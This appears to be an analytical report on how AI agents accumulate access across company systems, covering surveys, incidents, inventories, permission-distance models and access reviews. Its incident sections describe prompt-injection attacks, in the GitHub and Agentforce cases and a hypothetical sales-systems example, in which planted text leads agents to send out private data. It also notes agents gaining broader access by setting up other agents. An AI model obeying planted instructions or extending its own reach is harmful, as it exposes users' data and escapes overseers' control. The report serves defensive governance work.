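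That figure could be too high. On a hand-labelled set of 200 Skills, the software scored 94.5% on F1, a measure that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms. But half the Skills in that set were over-privileged. In the full collection most are clean, so there are many more chances for a false alarm. Suppose the software catches 94.5% of over-privileged Skills and wrongly flags 5.5% of clean ones, which would be consistent with its score. A true rate of 4.7% would then be enough to produce the observed 9.6%:

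0.945 × 4.7% + 0.055 × 95.3% ≈ 9.7%

Even 4.7% would be over 3,000 Skills, which is plenty to worry a company that lets its staff install them freely.

Agents don't seem to be much better at deciding how much access to give. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites two relevant benchmarks. In AuthBench, by Yan and colleagues, coding agents often left out necessary permissions and included unnecessary ones. In ClawArena-Team, by Xiong and colleagues, models in charge of other agents tended to give them too much access to the shared workspace. If a company lets an agent draft its own access request to save approvers time, the draft may look carefully reasoned but still ask for too much access in some places and too little in others.

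Researchers have measured tool servers the most. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the source code of 2,562 applications that use the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 1,438 (56%) contained code that uses the network, and 1,237 (48%) contained code that controls the underlying system, for example by starting other programs. The researchers also found 613 that used files in ways they considered risky.

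Li and colleagues call these "threats", but they counted sensitive operations without asking whether each application needed them. A tool that fetches web pages, for example, has to use the network. The 56% is therefore an estimate of how many servers could do harm if something went wrong, not how many hold too much access. The breakdown by category is also confusing, because developer tools have the highest reported total, 626 sensitive calls, but the four types of call listed for that category add up to 824. The broader conclusion, that many tool servers run with wide powers and little isolation, doesn't depend on this table.

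Another weakness of scanning code is that the published code may not match what a company runs. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of live servers, mentions version differences, added wrappers and operators' own settings as causes.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers 7,973 live servers. About 29% relied on fixed tokens or API keys and about 30% used OAuth. The remaining two-fifths include servers that don't check who is connecting. One of these was connected to a customer records system, and anyone who could reach it could query more than 5,000 records containing names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Whoever approved that connection presumably meant to give access only to one company's agent.

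Those figures suggest that fixed keys are still about as common as OAuth tokens on these servers. They describe only how servers identify their callers, and a server that uses OAuth can still hold far too much access.

The only large figures on how access changes over time come from Veza, which sells software for governing access and has data on more than 230 billion permissions at its customers. In a report cited by Kurtz and Krawiecka, Veza classed 5% of the permissions as ungoverned in 2024 and 28% in 2025. The increase could mean that companies lost control of almost a quarter of their permissions in a year, in which case access reviews would be failing on an enormous scale. It could also mean that Veza gained customers with messier systems, or began to detect permissions it had previously missed. To separate these explanations, Veza would have to follow the same companies with the same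 method in both years.

### What companies say about themselves

Most of the widely circulated survey figures on agents' access come from firms that sell products to control that access. In a survey by Delinea, which sells software for managing privileged access, 87% of organisations say their identity security is ready for AI, while 46% of respondents call their governance of AI identities deficient, according to Help Net Security's *The hidden risk of non-human identities in AI adoption*. The article gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the questions.

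If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% of them (87 + 46 − 100) said both that they were prepared and that their governance was deficient. The two answers can be consistent, since a security manager may think that the department is in decent shape overall but has not yet dealt with agents. It is also easier to admit to one specific weakness than to say that one's department is unprepared. The 46% is probably more informative, because respondents had less reason to exaggerate it, though it depends on what each of them understood by "deficient".

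In the same survey, 82% of respondents are confident that they can discover non-human identities with access to production systems, but fewer than a third check in real time what these identities do. These answers are compatible, because a company can have a complete list of its agents without looking at their activity. The survey also found that 53% regularly come across unauthorised AI tools and agents. A "no" to this question is hard to interpret, because a company that doesn't search for them won't find any, and the companies that report the problem may be better at detecting it.

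Survey questions about practice are more useful than questions about confidence. Delinea found that 74% of respondents consider standing access (access held all the time) necessary to keep their non-human identities and agents running reliably, and 59% say they have no workable alternative. Long-lived credentials were more common than just-in-time access, at 34% against 16%. These answers are consistent with the retailer example, in which the project team reused the reporting account because it was quick and it worked. They also describe a large market for Delinea's products, which is a reason to check the original questions before relying on the exact percentages.

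Surveys by different vendors disagree about how many companies have the problem.

- Delinea reports that 46% call their AI identity governance deficient.
- CyberArk, which also sells identity security, had the research firm Vanson Bourne question 2,600 security decision-makers in 20 countries. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that 68% lacked identity security controls for AI.
- Okta, a provider of login and identity services, found that only 10% had a well-developed strategy for non-human identities, although 91% were using agents. The source for this is Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, an article by an Okta employee on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog.

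Surveys put the share of companies with weak governance at 46%, 68% and 90%. Sampling error for 2,600 randomly chosen respondents would be only about two percentage points either way, so the differences more likely come from the questions and from who answered them. "Deficient", "no controls" and "no well-developed strategy" are very different standards, and almost any company could be said to lack a well-developed strategy.

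The survey *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, which Kurtz and Krawiecka also cite, covered more than 900 executives and technical staff. It found that 88% of their organisations had a confirmed or suspected security incident involving an agent in the past year. That figure combines proven data leaks with suspicions based on a strange log entry, and it doesn't show whether the agent's access had anything to do with either. The survey also found that only 22% of teams treated agents as separate identities. This is more useful for somebody planning an access review, because the other teams would presumably have trouble putting an agent on a review list.

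Counts of non-human identities vary even more. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite reports that put them at 17, 20 and 144 for every human identity. These figures probably don't all measure the same thing. The total depends heavily on whether a count includes only service accounts or also every token, key and device, and on which companies it covers. The ratios are also a poor measure of risk, because a thousand keys that each read one harmless file may matter less than one reporting account that can read every table.

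Kurtz and Krawiecka give two sources for their figure on shared API keys, and also for the claim that identity teams are responsible for only 44% of their company's machine identities. They attribute the 44% figure to IBM researchers in one place and to CyberArk in another. Both may have found the same number, but readers should check the original reports before quoting it.

Vendor-sponsored surveys can still be accurate, and the vendors may well have chosen their business because the problem is real. But even an impartial survey would struggle to measure excess access, because people can't report access they don't know about. The retailer's four approvers would probably all have said no if asked whether the support agent had too much access. A more useful survey would ask each respondent to pick one agent, list the systems it can reach, and name the person who approved that combined access.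 The number of respondents who couldn't answer would be more informative than any of the confidence scores.

### Stolen credentials

Incidents are easy to misread because writers on the subject tend to group together all breaches that involve a machine's access. Kurtz and Krawiecka, for example, count the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a failure to govern a machine identity and put the losses at $5.4 to $10 billion. But CrowdStrike's updating software needed permission to update customers' computers. A reviewer would rightly have kept that permission, and the outage would still have happened. To decide whether an incident is evidence of accumulated access, we need to know what access the software had, who approved it, and how it led to the damage.

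The best-known case involving an AI agent is the theft of tokens from Salesloft's Drift in August 2025. Drift includes a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Each company gave Drift OAuth tokens for its own account with Salesforce, a service for customer and sales records. According to Kolhe, attackers stole these tokens and used them to copy data from more than 700 organisations for about ten days from 8 August, before Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August.

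Someone at each customer had approved the connection. The attackers did the damage with stolen tokens and didn't have to trick the model. They could have done the same with tokens from an ordinary calendar application. Kolhe, who works on Okta's products for AI agents, presents the case as a warning about agents that cross between organisations, but the warning applies at least as well to any outside supplier that holds its customers' tokens.

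Accumulation made the theft worse in a way the customers couldn't see. Each customer approved one connection to its own records. Drift collected the tokens from all these approvals, and nobody outside the company could judge whether one supplier should hold so many. An access review at any single customer would have found one entry for Drift, with nothing to show that the connection shared a point of failure with hundreds of others.

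The records also contained credentials. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, the exposed support cases included 104 API tokens. If people have pasted keys into support cases, a permission listed as "read support cases" also gives access to whatever those keys open. An accurate account of Drift's effective authority at Cloudflare would have had to include those tokens.

A similar theft in March 2025 involved no AI agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe how attackers used a stolen personal access token to put malicious code into a popular component for GitHub workflows, which let them collect secrets from more than 23,000 repositories. Here too, one credential was enough because so many repositories depended on the component it could change.

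### A single broad grant

In May 2025 Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, of the security firm Invariant Labs, published an attack on a coding agent connected to GitHub. As Parkinson and colleagues summarise it, an attacker places an instruction in a public repository. The agent reads the instruction while working there and follows it, opening the user's private repositories and publishing what it finds.

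The agent could do this because its token covered every repository the user could open. Only the user had approved that token. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack.

The leak required the ability to read text from strangers, read private code and publish. One grant in one system provided all three, so this was not a case of access accumulating across systems. A reviewer could have found the problem without comparing permissions across departments, by looking at one token and understanding what its scope allowed, though that is hard when the scope is just called "repo". The demonstration shows that the attack was possible on a real service, but not how often anyone has carried out such an attack.

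Kolhe describes a comparable weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's own platform for agents. An outsider could plant instructions in a customer record, and an agent that read the record might then send data to an outside address. Salesforce responded by limiting the addresses its agents can send output to. This removed one of the abilities that made the agents' access to customer records dangerous, but did not change the access itself.

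### Looking for a clear case of accumulation

Neither the Drift theft nor the GitHub demonstration shows an agent doing harm through permissions that different people approved in different systems. Kolhe gives a plausible but hypothetical example of this, in which an agent connected to three sales systems uses one credential to read a hidden instruction in one system and a second credential to send out records from another. The example closely resembles the retailer's stolen home address.

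Kurtz and Krawiecka cite a vulnerability in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work, as a real case of prompt injection. In their account of the vulnerability (CVE-2025-12420, nicknamed BodySnatcher), planted text set off actions through an agent's accumulated privileges, and there weren't adequate records to reconstruct what had happened. If their account is right, this case is the most direct evidence available for the risk that they rate Critical.

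This account is uncertain because the flaw may have been in authentication, with the system failing to establish who was making a request. An attacker using prompt injection has to mislead a legitimate user's agent, whereas one exploiting an authentication failure passes as a legitimate user and can tell the agent what to do. To guard against prompt injection, a company would separate the agent's access to untrusted text from its more dangerous permissions. If authentication is at fault, the vendor has to repair the identity check, and cutting back the agent's permissions only limits what an intruder can do before then.

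Kurtz and Krawiecka's description of the case also doesn't support the words "accumulated privileges". They don't say which permissions the agent had gathered, in which systems, or who had approved them. An agent given broad rights on its first day has too much access without having accumulated it. The case is best left out of any argument about how often accumulation does harm until somebody compares their account with ServiceNow's advisory and the discoverer's own report.

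The lack of a clear case is weaker evidence than it might seem. Investigators of a breach want to know how the attacker got in, and they can answer that with "a stolen token" or "a planted instruction". To identify accumulation, they would also have to list every permission the agent held at the time, when it was granted and who approved it. Companies can't produce that list after a breach if they never kept one, and they have little reason to publish it when they have just lost customers' data.

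## Finding every agent and computing what it can reach

A company has to know that an agent exists before it can list what the agent can do. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a company needs an inventory of its agents that shows who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is active. Working out what each agent's credentials allow in combination is a separate and harder job.

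### Where agents and their credentials turn up

No single system in a company lists all of its agents, so the search has to cover several places.

| Place | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider (the company's login service) | Agents and service accounts registered there | Keys that other systems issue directly |
| OAuth consents | Applications that staff have let into their accounts, with the scopes | Whether an application is an agent |
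| Cloud roles | What software on the company's cloud platform may do | Agents on laptops or at an outside vendor |
| Tool-server configurations | Which tools an agent is set up to use | What a tool server can do with its own credentials |
| Secret stores and source code | Keys and passwords that programs use | Which program is using a shared key |

The retailer's support agent would appear in several of these places under different names, and somebody has to work out that the entries all belong to one agent. Starting from the agent's configuration and following each connection outwards is easier, but that only works for agents the company already knows about.

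To find the others, Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend first searching source code and the automated jobs that build and release it. They report that 57% of exposed secrets originate in the code and 26% in those jobs. A key in the code shows that some program uses it, though that program may be an ordinary script rather than an agent.

*AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a way to automate part of the search. A program regularly reads the activity records of running AI systems and compares them with the registry. If a system has no entry, the program creates one, marks it as awaiting review and asks an administrator to assign an owner. This catches only agents that send records to the company's monitoring service, so it would probably miss an agent that an employee set up privately.

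### Agents on employees' laptops

Kurtz and Krawiecka use the term "shadow AI identity" for an agent that a department or developer deploys outside the formal process. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests how well software can find such agents on Windows computers. It cites a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed.

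Configuration files are useful evidence because they stay in place when the agent isn't running. Claude Desktop, Codex, Cursor and several other products each keep a file in the user's profile that lists their tool servers. Many products also read configuration files in project folders. Canale and Soulis's detector doesn't check those, so it misses any server listed only there.

Behaviour is a less reliable guide. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but so does a program that installs software packages. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that has nothing to do with AI. They ran 12 artificial agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads five times on one workstation. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. A new detector that also checks whether the remote service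 is a known AI provider flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs.

It had more trouble with agents that run intermittently, which a single scan caught about one time in three. If hourly scans were independent, eight in a row would miss such an agent about 4% of the time ((2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.04). But an agent that runs for two minutes at the same time every night could escape every scan. The detector also misses agents inside WSL 2, a Linux environment within Windows, and cloud agents, which leave nothing on the laptop to find. The test covered 24 programs on one machine, so it shows which kinds of agent escape detection, but not how many a company would miss.

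### What to record about each agent

Kurtz and Krawiecka's registry entry contains a unique identifier, identity type, business purpose, setup date, access grants, connected systems, human owner and next review date. An SC Media article that relies on staff of the identity vendor Saviynt adds the model and where it runs. To compute the agent's reach, a company also needs to record each of its credentials (the support agent has four), whose name each is in and who approved it.

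Technical standards don't yet require this much. SCIM is a widely used standard for copying user accounts from one system to another. *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equivalent record for agents. It requires only three fields of its own: a display name, a unique name and whether the agent is active. The owner field is optional, and the sample record leaves it out. An owner can be a group or another agent, so a completed field may not name a person.

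*SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) would add start and end dates and a choice of five states: established, active, suspended, quarantined and archived. Kushwaha deliberately leaves out tool permissions because they belong in the systems that make access decisions and because an incomplete list of forbidden actions gives false assurance. That is sensible, but it means a company could fill in every field of both proposals and still not know what its agents can do. Both proposals are early drafts by individuals and have no formal standing as standards.

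A registry is more likely to stay accurate if people need it for their work. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a registry on Amazon's AgentCore platform that agents search to find other agents to work with. The search leaves out drafts and retired agents, so a team that wants its agent to be found has to keep the entry current. Leaving a retired agent out of the search doesn't cancel its credentials, though, so it may still be able to log in.

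### Owners and their replacements

Kurtz and Krawiecka propose a campaign to assign owners, in which the identity team goes through the list with department heads and the people responsible for each application. The natural owner for the support agent is the head of customer support, since she knows what handling a complaint requires. She may need technical help to understand what the billing token's scopes allow.

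Microsoft separates these roles in Entra, its identity service. Every agent must have at least one sponsor. It may also have owners, who look after the technical side and can change settings that the sponsor can't, including some for authentication. These owners can be software. Whoever controls that software may be able to take over the agent, so any calculation of who can use the agent's access should include the software.

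Because owners change jobs, SC Media's article recommends naming a successor in advance. Microsoft says Entra offers workflows that notify managers and cosponsors and transfer sponsorship when a sponsor leaves or changes roles. According to Semperis, a security company, an agent may appear as unmanaged on Entra's overview page if an administrator deletes its departed sponsor's account, but if the administrator only disables the account, the agent still seems to have a sponsor and doesn't appear there. A name in the owner field may therefore belong to someone who has left, so somebody should compare the names with the list of current staff.

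An agent can also outlive its purpose while its owner is still at the company. Kurtz and Krawiecka call this an orphaned identity, although other writers use the term for an agent without an owner. Some signs are easy to search for, such as a closed project or a credential unused for months. Kushwaha gives a query that finds agents still listed as active after their end date. A person needs to check these signs, because an agent that prepares the annual accounts will look abandoned for most of the year. An account can also look active after its agent has been deleted. Microsoft notes that deleting an agent from Entra leaves behind any user account that belonged to it, and that the account isn't shown as disabled even though it can no longer log in.

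### Estimating how many agents are missing

Kurtz and Krawiecka's plan aims to reach more than 80% confidence within six months that the registry is complete, and to have an owner for more than 90% of active identities. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the plan in a long-term study. Both targets are also hard to measure, because a company can't calculate what share of its agents it has found without knowing how many there are.

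A method that ecologists use to count animals can roughly estimate how many agents are still missing from an inventory. Suppose the identity provider lists 60 agents, and a separate search of laptops and code finds 40, including 24 of those 60. The search therefore found 40% of the listed agents. If it found the same share of all agents, the total is about 40 / 0.4 = 100. The two lists together contain 76, so about 24 are still missing.

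The estimate assumes that an agent's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other, which is doubtful here. Well-documented agents tend to appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too low, while employees who avoid registration may keep their agents on laptops, which would make it too high. The estimate is still more useful than a manager's impression that the list is nearly complete.

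### Adding up what one agent can do

Once the company has listed the agent and its credentials, it can compute the agent's effective authority. Kurtz and Krawiecka advise auditing "effective permissions, not just formally assigned roles", but give no procedure. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, cites work that treats access as a graph and defines the scope of an action's impact as every resource its holder can reach. The company can work out the support agent's reach in the same way, one layer at a time.

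| Layer | What it adds for the support agent | Where to find this out |
|---|---|---|
| Declared grants | The customer table, invoices, refunds up to $250, the support guides and the support mailbox | The four approvals and later changes |
| Actual rights of each credential | Every table in the customer database, and every document the head of support can open | The rights of the reporting account and of the head of support |
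| Tool servers | Automatic forwarding of incoming mail, which the vendor's server happens to offer | The server's list of functions and the rights of its mailbox key |
| Stored credentials | The courier company's customer portal, whose password is in one of the documents | A search of everything the agent can read |
| Other agents | Payroll files, through the help-desk agent | A map of which agents read what others write |

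The access in the last row takes several steps. The support agent can send e-mail, and the help-desk agent accepts e-mailed requests to join staff groups. If the help-desk agent adds the head of support to the payroll group, she can open the payroll files in the document store. The support agent has a token for everything she can open, so it can then open them too, even though no administrator has changed its own permissions.

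The calculation has to be repeated because a new item can lead to others. Once the courier password is on the list, somebody needs to check what that account can open. The work is finished when a complete pass adds nothing new, which always happens eventually if the set of accounts and permissions is fixed. If the agent can create new agents or issue keys, the list may keep growing, the situation Harrison and colleagues showed to be so difficult. Kushwaha also warns that an agent with little authority can gain more by setting up another agent with broader access than its own.

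It helps to record how the agent reaches each item. The support agent can already read every customer table on its own, but it can open the payroll files only if the help-desk agent approves a strange request. If the list doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of access, people will either be alarmed unnecessarily or learn to ignore it.

An agent's declared and effective authority can differ even when nobody makes a mistake. An approver describes a purpose, such as reading the guides, but the system permits anything the credential allows. Delegated access also changes with the access of the person who delegated it, so if a promotion gives the retailer's head of support more access, her agent gains it too. Effective authority can also be narrower than declared authority, for example when a firewall blocks a connection that the agent has permission to use. Before relying on the firewall,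 the company should check who can change it.

### Monitoring the total

A calculation like this is out of date as soon as somebody connects a new tool. Kurtz and Krawiecka propose a monitor that keeps "a real-time view of aggregate privilege across all systems for each AI agent". They describe it in one line and don't specify what information it would need. The steps above suggest at least the following:

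- a record that links each agent to every account, token and key it uses, including those in other people's names
- the rights of each credential in every system, translated into common terms, since "repo" in one system and "reader" in another can't be compared directly
- the functions of each tool server and the credentials it uses for onward connections
- the message channels and shared files through which agents can influence each other
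- prompt notice of changes, including changes to the access of anyone who has delegated authority to an agent
- the total access that somebody has approved for the agent

Of these, companies are most likely to lack the approved total. Without it, the monitor can show that an agent gained 100 new pairs of permissions in June, but not whether that was too many. The retailer would have to ask one person to approve the support agent's combined access.

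Getting the information in real time is difficult too. Kushwaha notes that SCIM systems learn of changes by checking at intervals, and recommends separate event messages for changes that need a quick response. Getting information from outside vendors is harder still, because the retailer can't inspect the mail vendor's server and has to rely on what the vendor discloses. Where the monitor has no information, it should show the agent's access as unknown, because a blank would look like no access.

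### Measuring how far apart permissions are

A list of everything an agent can reach may have thousands of entries. Parisel proposes a calculation called "least autonomy" to decide which combinations deserve attention. It limits what agents can do in combination, in addition to the usual limits on each permission.

The calculation starts with a tree. The whole company is the root, at depth 0. Its divisions are at depth 1, their departments at depth 2, and so on down to individual resources such as a table or a mailbox. For any two resources, Parisel finds their lowest common ancestor, the smallest part of the company that contains both. If this ancestor is at depth *D*, the basic distance between the resources is 2^−(2*D* + 1). The distance is 1/2 if the ancestor is the root, 1/8 if it is one level down and 1/32 if it is two levels down.

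Parisel then multiplies this by a number from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. Each resource's label records whether it involves direct access or the power to approve someone else's, and whether confidentiality, integrity or both are at stake. Labels combine along the path from the root. For example, a folder labelled for approval power and confidentiality has a multiplier of 1.35. If it contains a file labelled for approval power and integrity, also 1.35, the file gets the combined label and a multiplier of 1.50. A pair of resources gets the higher of their two multipliers. Because each level of the tree changes the distance by a factor of four and sensitivity changes it by at most two, two resources in different divisions always score higher than two in the same division.

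Suppose the retailer wants the distance between the customer table and the support mailbox, and the higher multiplier is 1.5. If the table belongs to the IT division and the mailbox to customer service, they meet only at the root:

1.5 × 2^−1 = 0.75

If the retailer's tree puts both under a single operations division, they meet one level down:

1.5 × 2^−3 = 0.1875

### From distances to dangerous combinations

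The next step is to draw arrows between agents that can influence each other through shared resources or messages. For a shared resource, Parisel calculates the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. For a message channel, the calculation covers all of each agent's actions. The distance indicates how much of the company the agents' contact spans. The company draws an arrow only if the distance reaches a threshold it chooses.

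A group of agents satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

1. No agent's actions, including those of agents it can influence, are further apart than a chosen budget.
2. The company has explicitly allowed every arrow.
3. No two agents form a dangerous combination.

Parisel defines three dangerous combinations. In authorisation composition, an agent can both approve another agent's access and influence that agent. In decision manipulation, an agent influences the one that approves its access. In cross-domain composition, one agent can influence another, and their combined reach covers two areas the company has decided to keep apart, such as production systems and financial controls.

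The calculation is easy for a computer. For 100 agents with 20 permissions each, the computer compares at most 100 × 99 × 20² pairs, or just under 4 million.

### Parisel's example

Parisel applies the model to an invented company with 18 resources and ten agents. The threshold for an arrow is 0.21875, which is the distance between sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering (1.75 × 1/8). The budget for a single agent is 0.5. The company has allowed every arrow, so the example tests only the budget and the dangerous combinations.

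| Case | Highest distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent writes audit evidence and reads legal holds, with no contact with other agents | 0.875 | Over budget |
| An agent with a market rate feed passes work to one that reads a signing key | 0.21875 | Influence, but no violation |
| An agent with finance and corporate audit files passes work to one in Engineering | 0.875 | Influence, and the first agent is over budget |
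| An agent that handles wire transfers approves and influences another's access to a release | 0.21875 | Authorisation composition |
| An agent supplies evidence to the agent that decides on its request | 0.21875 | Decision manipulation |
| One agent reads a compliance bulletin | 0 | No problem |

The company as a whole fails, even though all four agents in the two dangerous combinations are within the budget and would have passed individual checks. That is the best argument for the model, because it finds problems that a longer list of permissions wouldn't make obvious.

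The result in this example also depends heavily on the threshold and budget the company chooses. Three of the four arrows score exactly 0.21875, the same as the threshold. If the company raised the threshold to 0.22, those arrows would disappear, and so would both dangerous combinations. If it also raised the budget to 0.875, the same ten agents would pass with the same permissions. Parisel describes both numbers as policy choices and advises companies to record their reasons for the threshold.

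The model can also miss a real problem, because it applies the approval tests only to arrows that reach the threshold. The deciding agent's arrow scores 0.21875 because that agent can read a deployment policy in Engineering. Without that permission, the score would fall to 1.75/32, or about 0.055, and the model would no longer report decision manipulation, even though the requesting agent would still be supplying the evidence for its own approval. A threshold of zero would avoid this, but the company would then have to consider every contact between agents.

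### What the score leaves out

For the retailer, the layout of the tree may be a bigger problem. With a budget of 0.5, the support agent fails if the customer table and the mailbox are in different divisions (0.75) and passes if they are in the same one (0.1875). The fraudster's e-mail works equally well either way. Organisational distance is a reasonable guide to whether the same manager is likely to have considered two permissions together, but a poor guide to what somebody could do with them.

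The distance also doesn't depend on what the agent does to a resource. Reading a table and deleting it are zero distance apart, because both involve the same place in the tree. Parisel leaves a scale for the severity of operations to future work, along with risks such as lost availability and financial loss. The model doesn't represent time either, so it can't account for a delay between withdrawing a permission and the agent losing it.

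An arrow doesn't prove that data flows between two agents. In Parisel's model, a path through three agents may depend on two unrelated queues. The middle agent reads from one and writes to the other, but may never copy anything between them. The company would have to check the agent's logs or test it to find out whether it does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two separate graphs, one for who has authority over what and another for where content comes from and where it can go.

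*Bounded Agents* (2026) measures reach as the agent works. Each resource has a weight between 0 and 1, and each agent has a budget that its actions use up. Suppose an agent starts with a budget of 1 and has used 0.7. A payroll file with a weight of 0.4 is now out of reach, even though the agent has permission to open it. Unlike Parisel's fixed map, this method accounts for what the agent has already done in a task. But someone has to choose the weights, and a company that sets them too low will get little protection.

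Parisel's evidence is a worked example, and the paper leaves to later research how to set the threshold and budget and how accurate the warnings are. A company could begin that research by running the calculation on its own agents and trying the 20 highest-scoring combinations in a test environment. If most turn out to be impossible, the tree or the threshold needs to change before anyone uses the scores to approve an agent.

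## Why access reviews built for employees miss agents

Suppose the retailer runs its quarterly access review in June, a few months after the support agent started work. The identity team exports a list of accounts from each system and sends each entry to the person it thinks is responsible. The review handles the agent's four connections as follows.

| Connection | What appears on the list | Who receives the entry | Likely result |
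|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | The reporting account, which can read every table | Database administrator | Kept, because the nightly report needs it |
| Billing system | Nothing, because the export covers only employees' accounts | Nobody | No review |
| Document store | The head of support's own access | Her manager | Kept, because she needs it for her job |
| E-mail | Nothing, because the vendor holds the key | Nobody | No review |

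Every reviewer made a defensible decision, and an auditor would find the records in order, but the agent still has all the access it had in May. Several faults cause this, so a company that fixes only one may see little improvement.

### No manager, and sometimes no entry

An employee's manager knows what the job involves, but the knowledge needed to review an agent's access is usually split between business and security staff. According to an SC Media article on governing agents' identities, business staff often lack the technical background to judge an agent's access, while security staff can see how broad it is but not whether the business needs it. For example, the head of support knows that handling a complaint doesn't require the survey table but not that the reporting account can read it, while the database administrator knows what the account can read but not what handling a complaint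 involves. The article gives no data on how common this is.

The billing identity and the mailbox key are missed for a simpler reason. The retailer's identity team builds its review list from personnel records so that every entry can go to a manager, and accounts that don't belong to a person never reach a reviewer.

The document-store token is easier to overlook because the review lists it under the head of support's name. The same happens when an employee runs an agent on her own computer under her own account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's identity specialists, describes this as a common and convenient arrangement that lets the agent impersonate the user and act with all of her access. A manager who confirms a developer's access therefore also confirms her agent's, perhaps without knowing that she has one, so a company can review every account and still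 overlook agents.

### Entries that reviewers can't read

Suppose the database administrator is on holiday and the entry for the customer database goes to the head of support instead. It reads "svc-rpt-02, db_datareader". The second part is a standard role in Microsoft's SQL Server that lets its holder read every table in a database, but she has no reason to know that. She didn't request the access and doesn't know what depends on it. If she revokes it and the nightly report fails, finance will call the next morning. She will probably keep it, since no one will notice if she does.

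Finding out what an entry allows takes far longer than ticking a box. *An Inverse Approach to Windows' Resource-Based Permission Mechanism* (2023) timed people using Windows' built-in tool to look up one user's rights on ten folders. They took 14.47 minutes on average, or almost a minute and a half per folder. At that pace, a reviewer with 160 entries would need nearly four hours.

### One system at a time

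Suppose the identity team corrects all of this, so that all four entries reach people who understand them. The database administrator cuts the agent's access back to the customer table, and the head of support limits its token to the guides. This is an improvement, but the agent can still read customers' addresses and send e-mail to strangers, because it needs both permissions and each reviewer was right to keep the one they reviewed.

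Reviews of employees' access have the same weakness, to a lesser degree. A manager may get the billing and returns lists in different weeks, but since she gets both, she may notice that one person can accept a returned item and pay the refund. The agent's entries, however, go to four people who may never talk to each other.

Security Today's *The Rise Of AI Agents Is Breaking Access Governance*, a 2026 opinion article, describes a hypothetical hospital agent that summarises patients' records, drawing on their histories, laboratory results, imaging data and bills. Each read is authorised, but the summary combines information that the hospital governs under separate compliance rules. Someone reviewing access to the laboratory system would see only that the agent has permission to read laboratory results.

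### New behaviour, same permissions

An access list changes only when somebody changes a permission. Security Today points out that a new model, a new tool or a change in how an agent's steps fit together can expand what the agent can do without changing its access profile. For example, the mail vendor could have added automatic forwarding to its tool server after the IT administrator approved the connection, and the agent's key would have stayed the same.

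Changing the model can matter as much. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, one model turned to a powerful tool too early in 2.6% of tasks and another in 64.9%. The retailer could swap one of these models for the other to save money without changing any permissions. A reviewer who compared June's permission list with March's would find no difference, and so would seem to have good reason to keep every permission.

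### Nobody leaves

Agents don't resign, so the personnel system never notifies the identity team to close their accounts. In an example from SC Media, an agent built for a three-month data migration can keep its database access indefinitely if the company removes access only when a person leaves.

The quarterly review catches employee access that the personnel process missed, but it may be the only process that would ever remove the migration agent's access. A company that relies on the review for this needs to know how good reviewers are at spotting unneeded access.

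### How well people review each other's access

Reviewers are not very good at access reviews, even when the access belongs to employees. In an early study of the problem, *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people about access reviews. Interviewees described difficulties with the number of entries, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. The researchers then designed an interface, AuthzMap, and had 340 participants compare it with two commercial systems. AuthzMap made reviewers more efficient in five of seven scenarios, but it evidently did little to help them decide correctly, since it improved accuracy in one task and reduced it in another.

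In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024), Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues asked ten specialists how much of the access in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive, and the average estimate was 22.8%. But in one real review, which they cite from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021), reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the entries. If 22.8% of that company's access was excessive and every revocation was correct, the reviewers found about 5% of the excess (1.2 / 22.8). This is a rough figure because the 22.8% is expert opinion about organisations in general, and the company may have had less excess access than most. Still, the reviewers would have found at least half of the excess only if it made up no more than 2.4% of the company's access.

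The specialists' stories suggest why. One company required reviewers to write a note for each decision, and one reviewer entered question marks every time. Some employees filter the identity team's reminders into a folder they never open. Baumer and colleagues also report, from the earlier interviews, that some organisations hold reviews every quarter when the rules require only one a year, hoping that enough people will take part in at least one.

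They then ran an experiment with 102 students, mostly of business informatics and IT security. Each student played the manager of a marketing department and reviewed 160 permissions, half of which were excessive. A one-page description of the department's three teams contained enough information to get every answer right. The software preselected "accept" for every entry in one group, "reject" in another, and nothing in the third.

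| Starting choice | Average time | Entries accepted | Accepted entries that were excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 22.9% |

The students in the first row accepted about 92 entries, of which about 19 were excessive. They found about 61 of the 80 excessive permissions, or 76%, while spending less than ten seconds on each entry. Starting from "reject" made students revoke more, but they removed more legitimate permissions and didn't find more of the excessive ones. A company that sets its review software to suggest "revoke" will probably get more revocations, but not more accurate ones. Two of the students left every entry at its starting choice.

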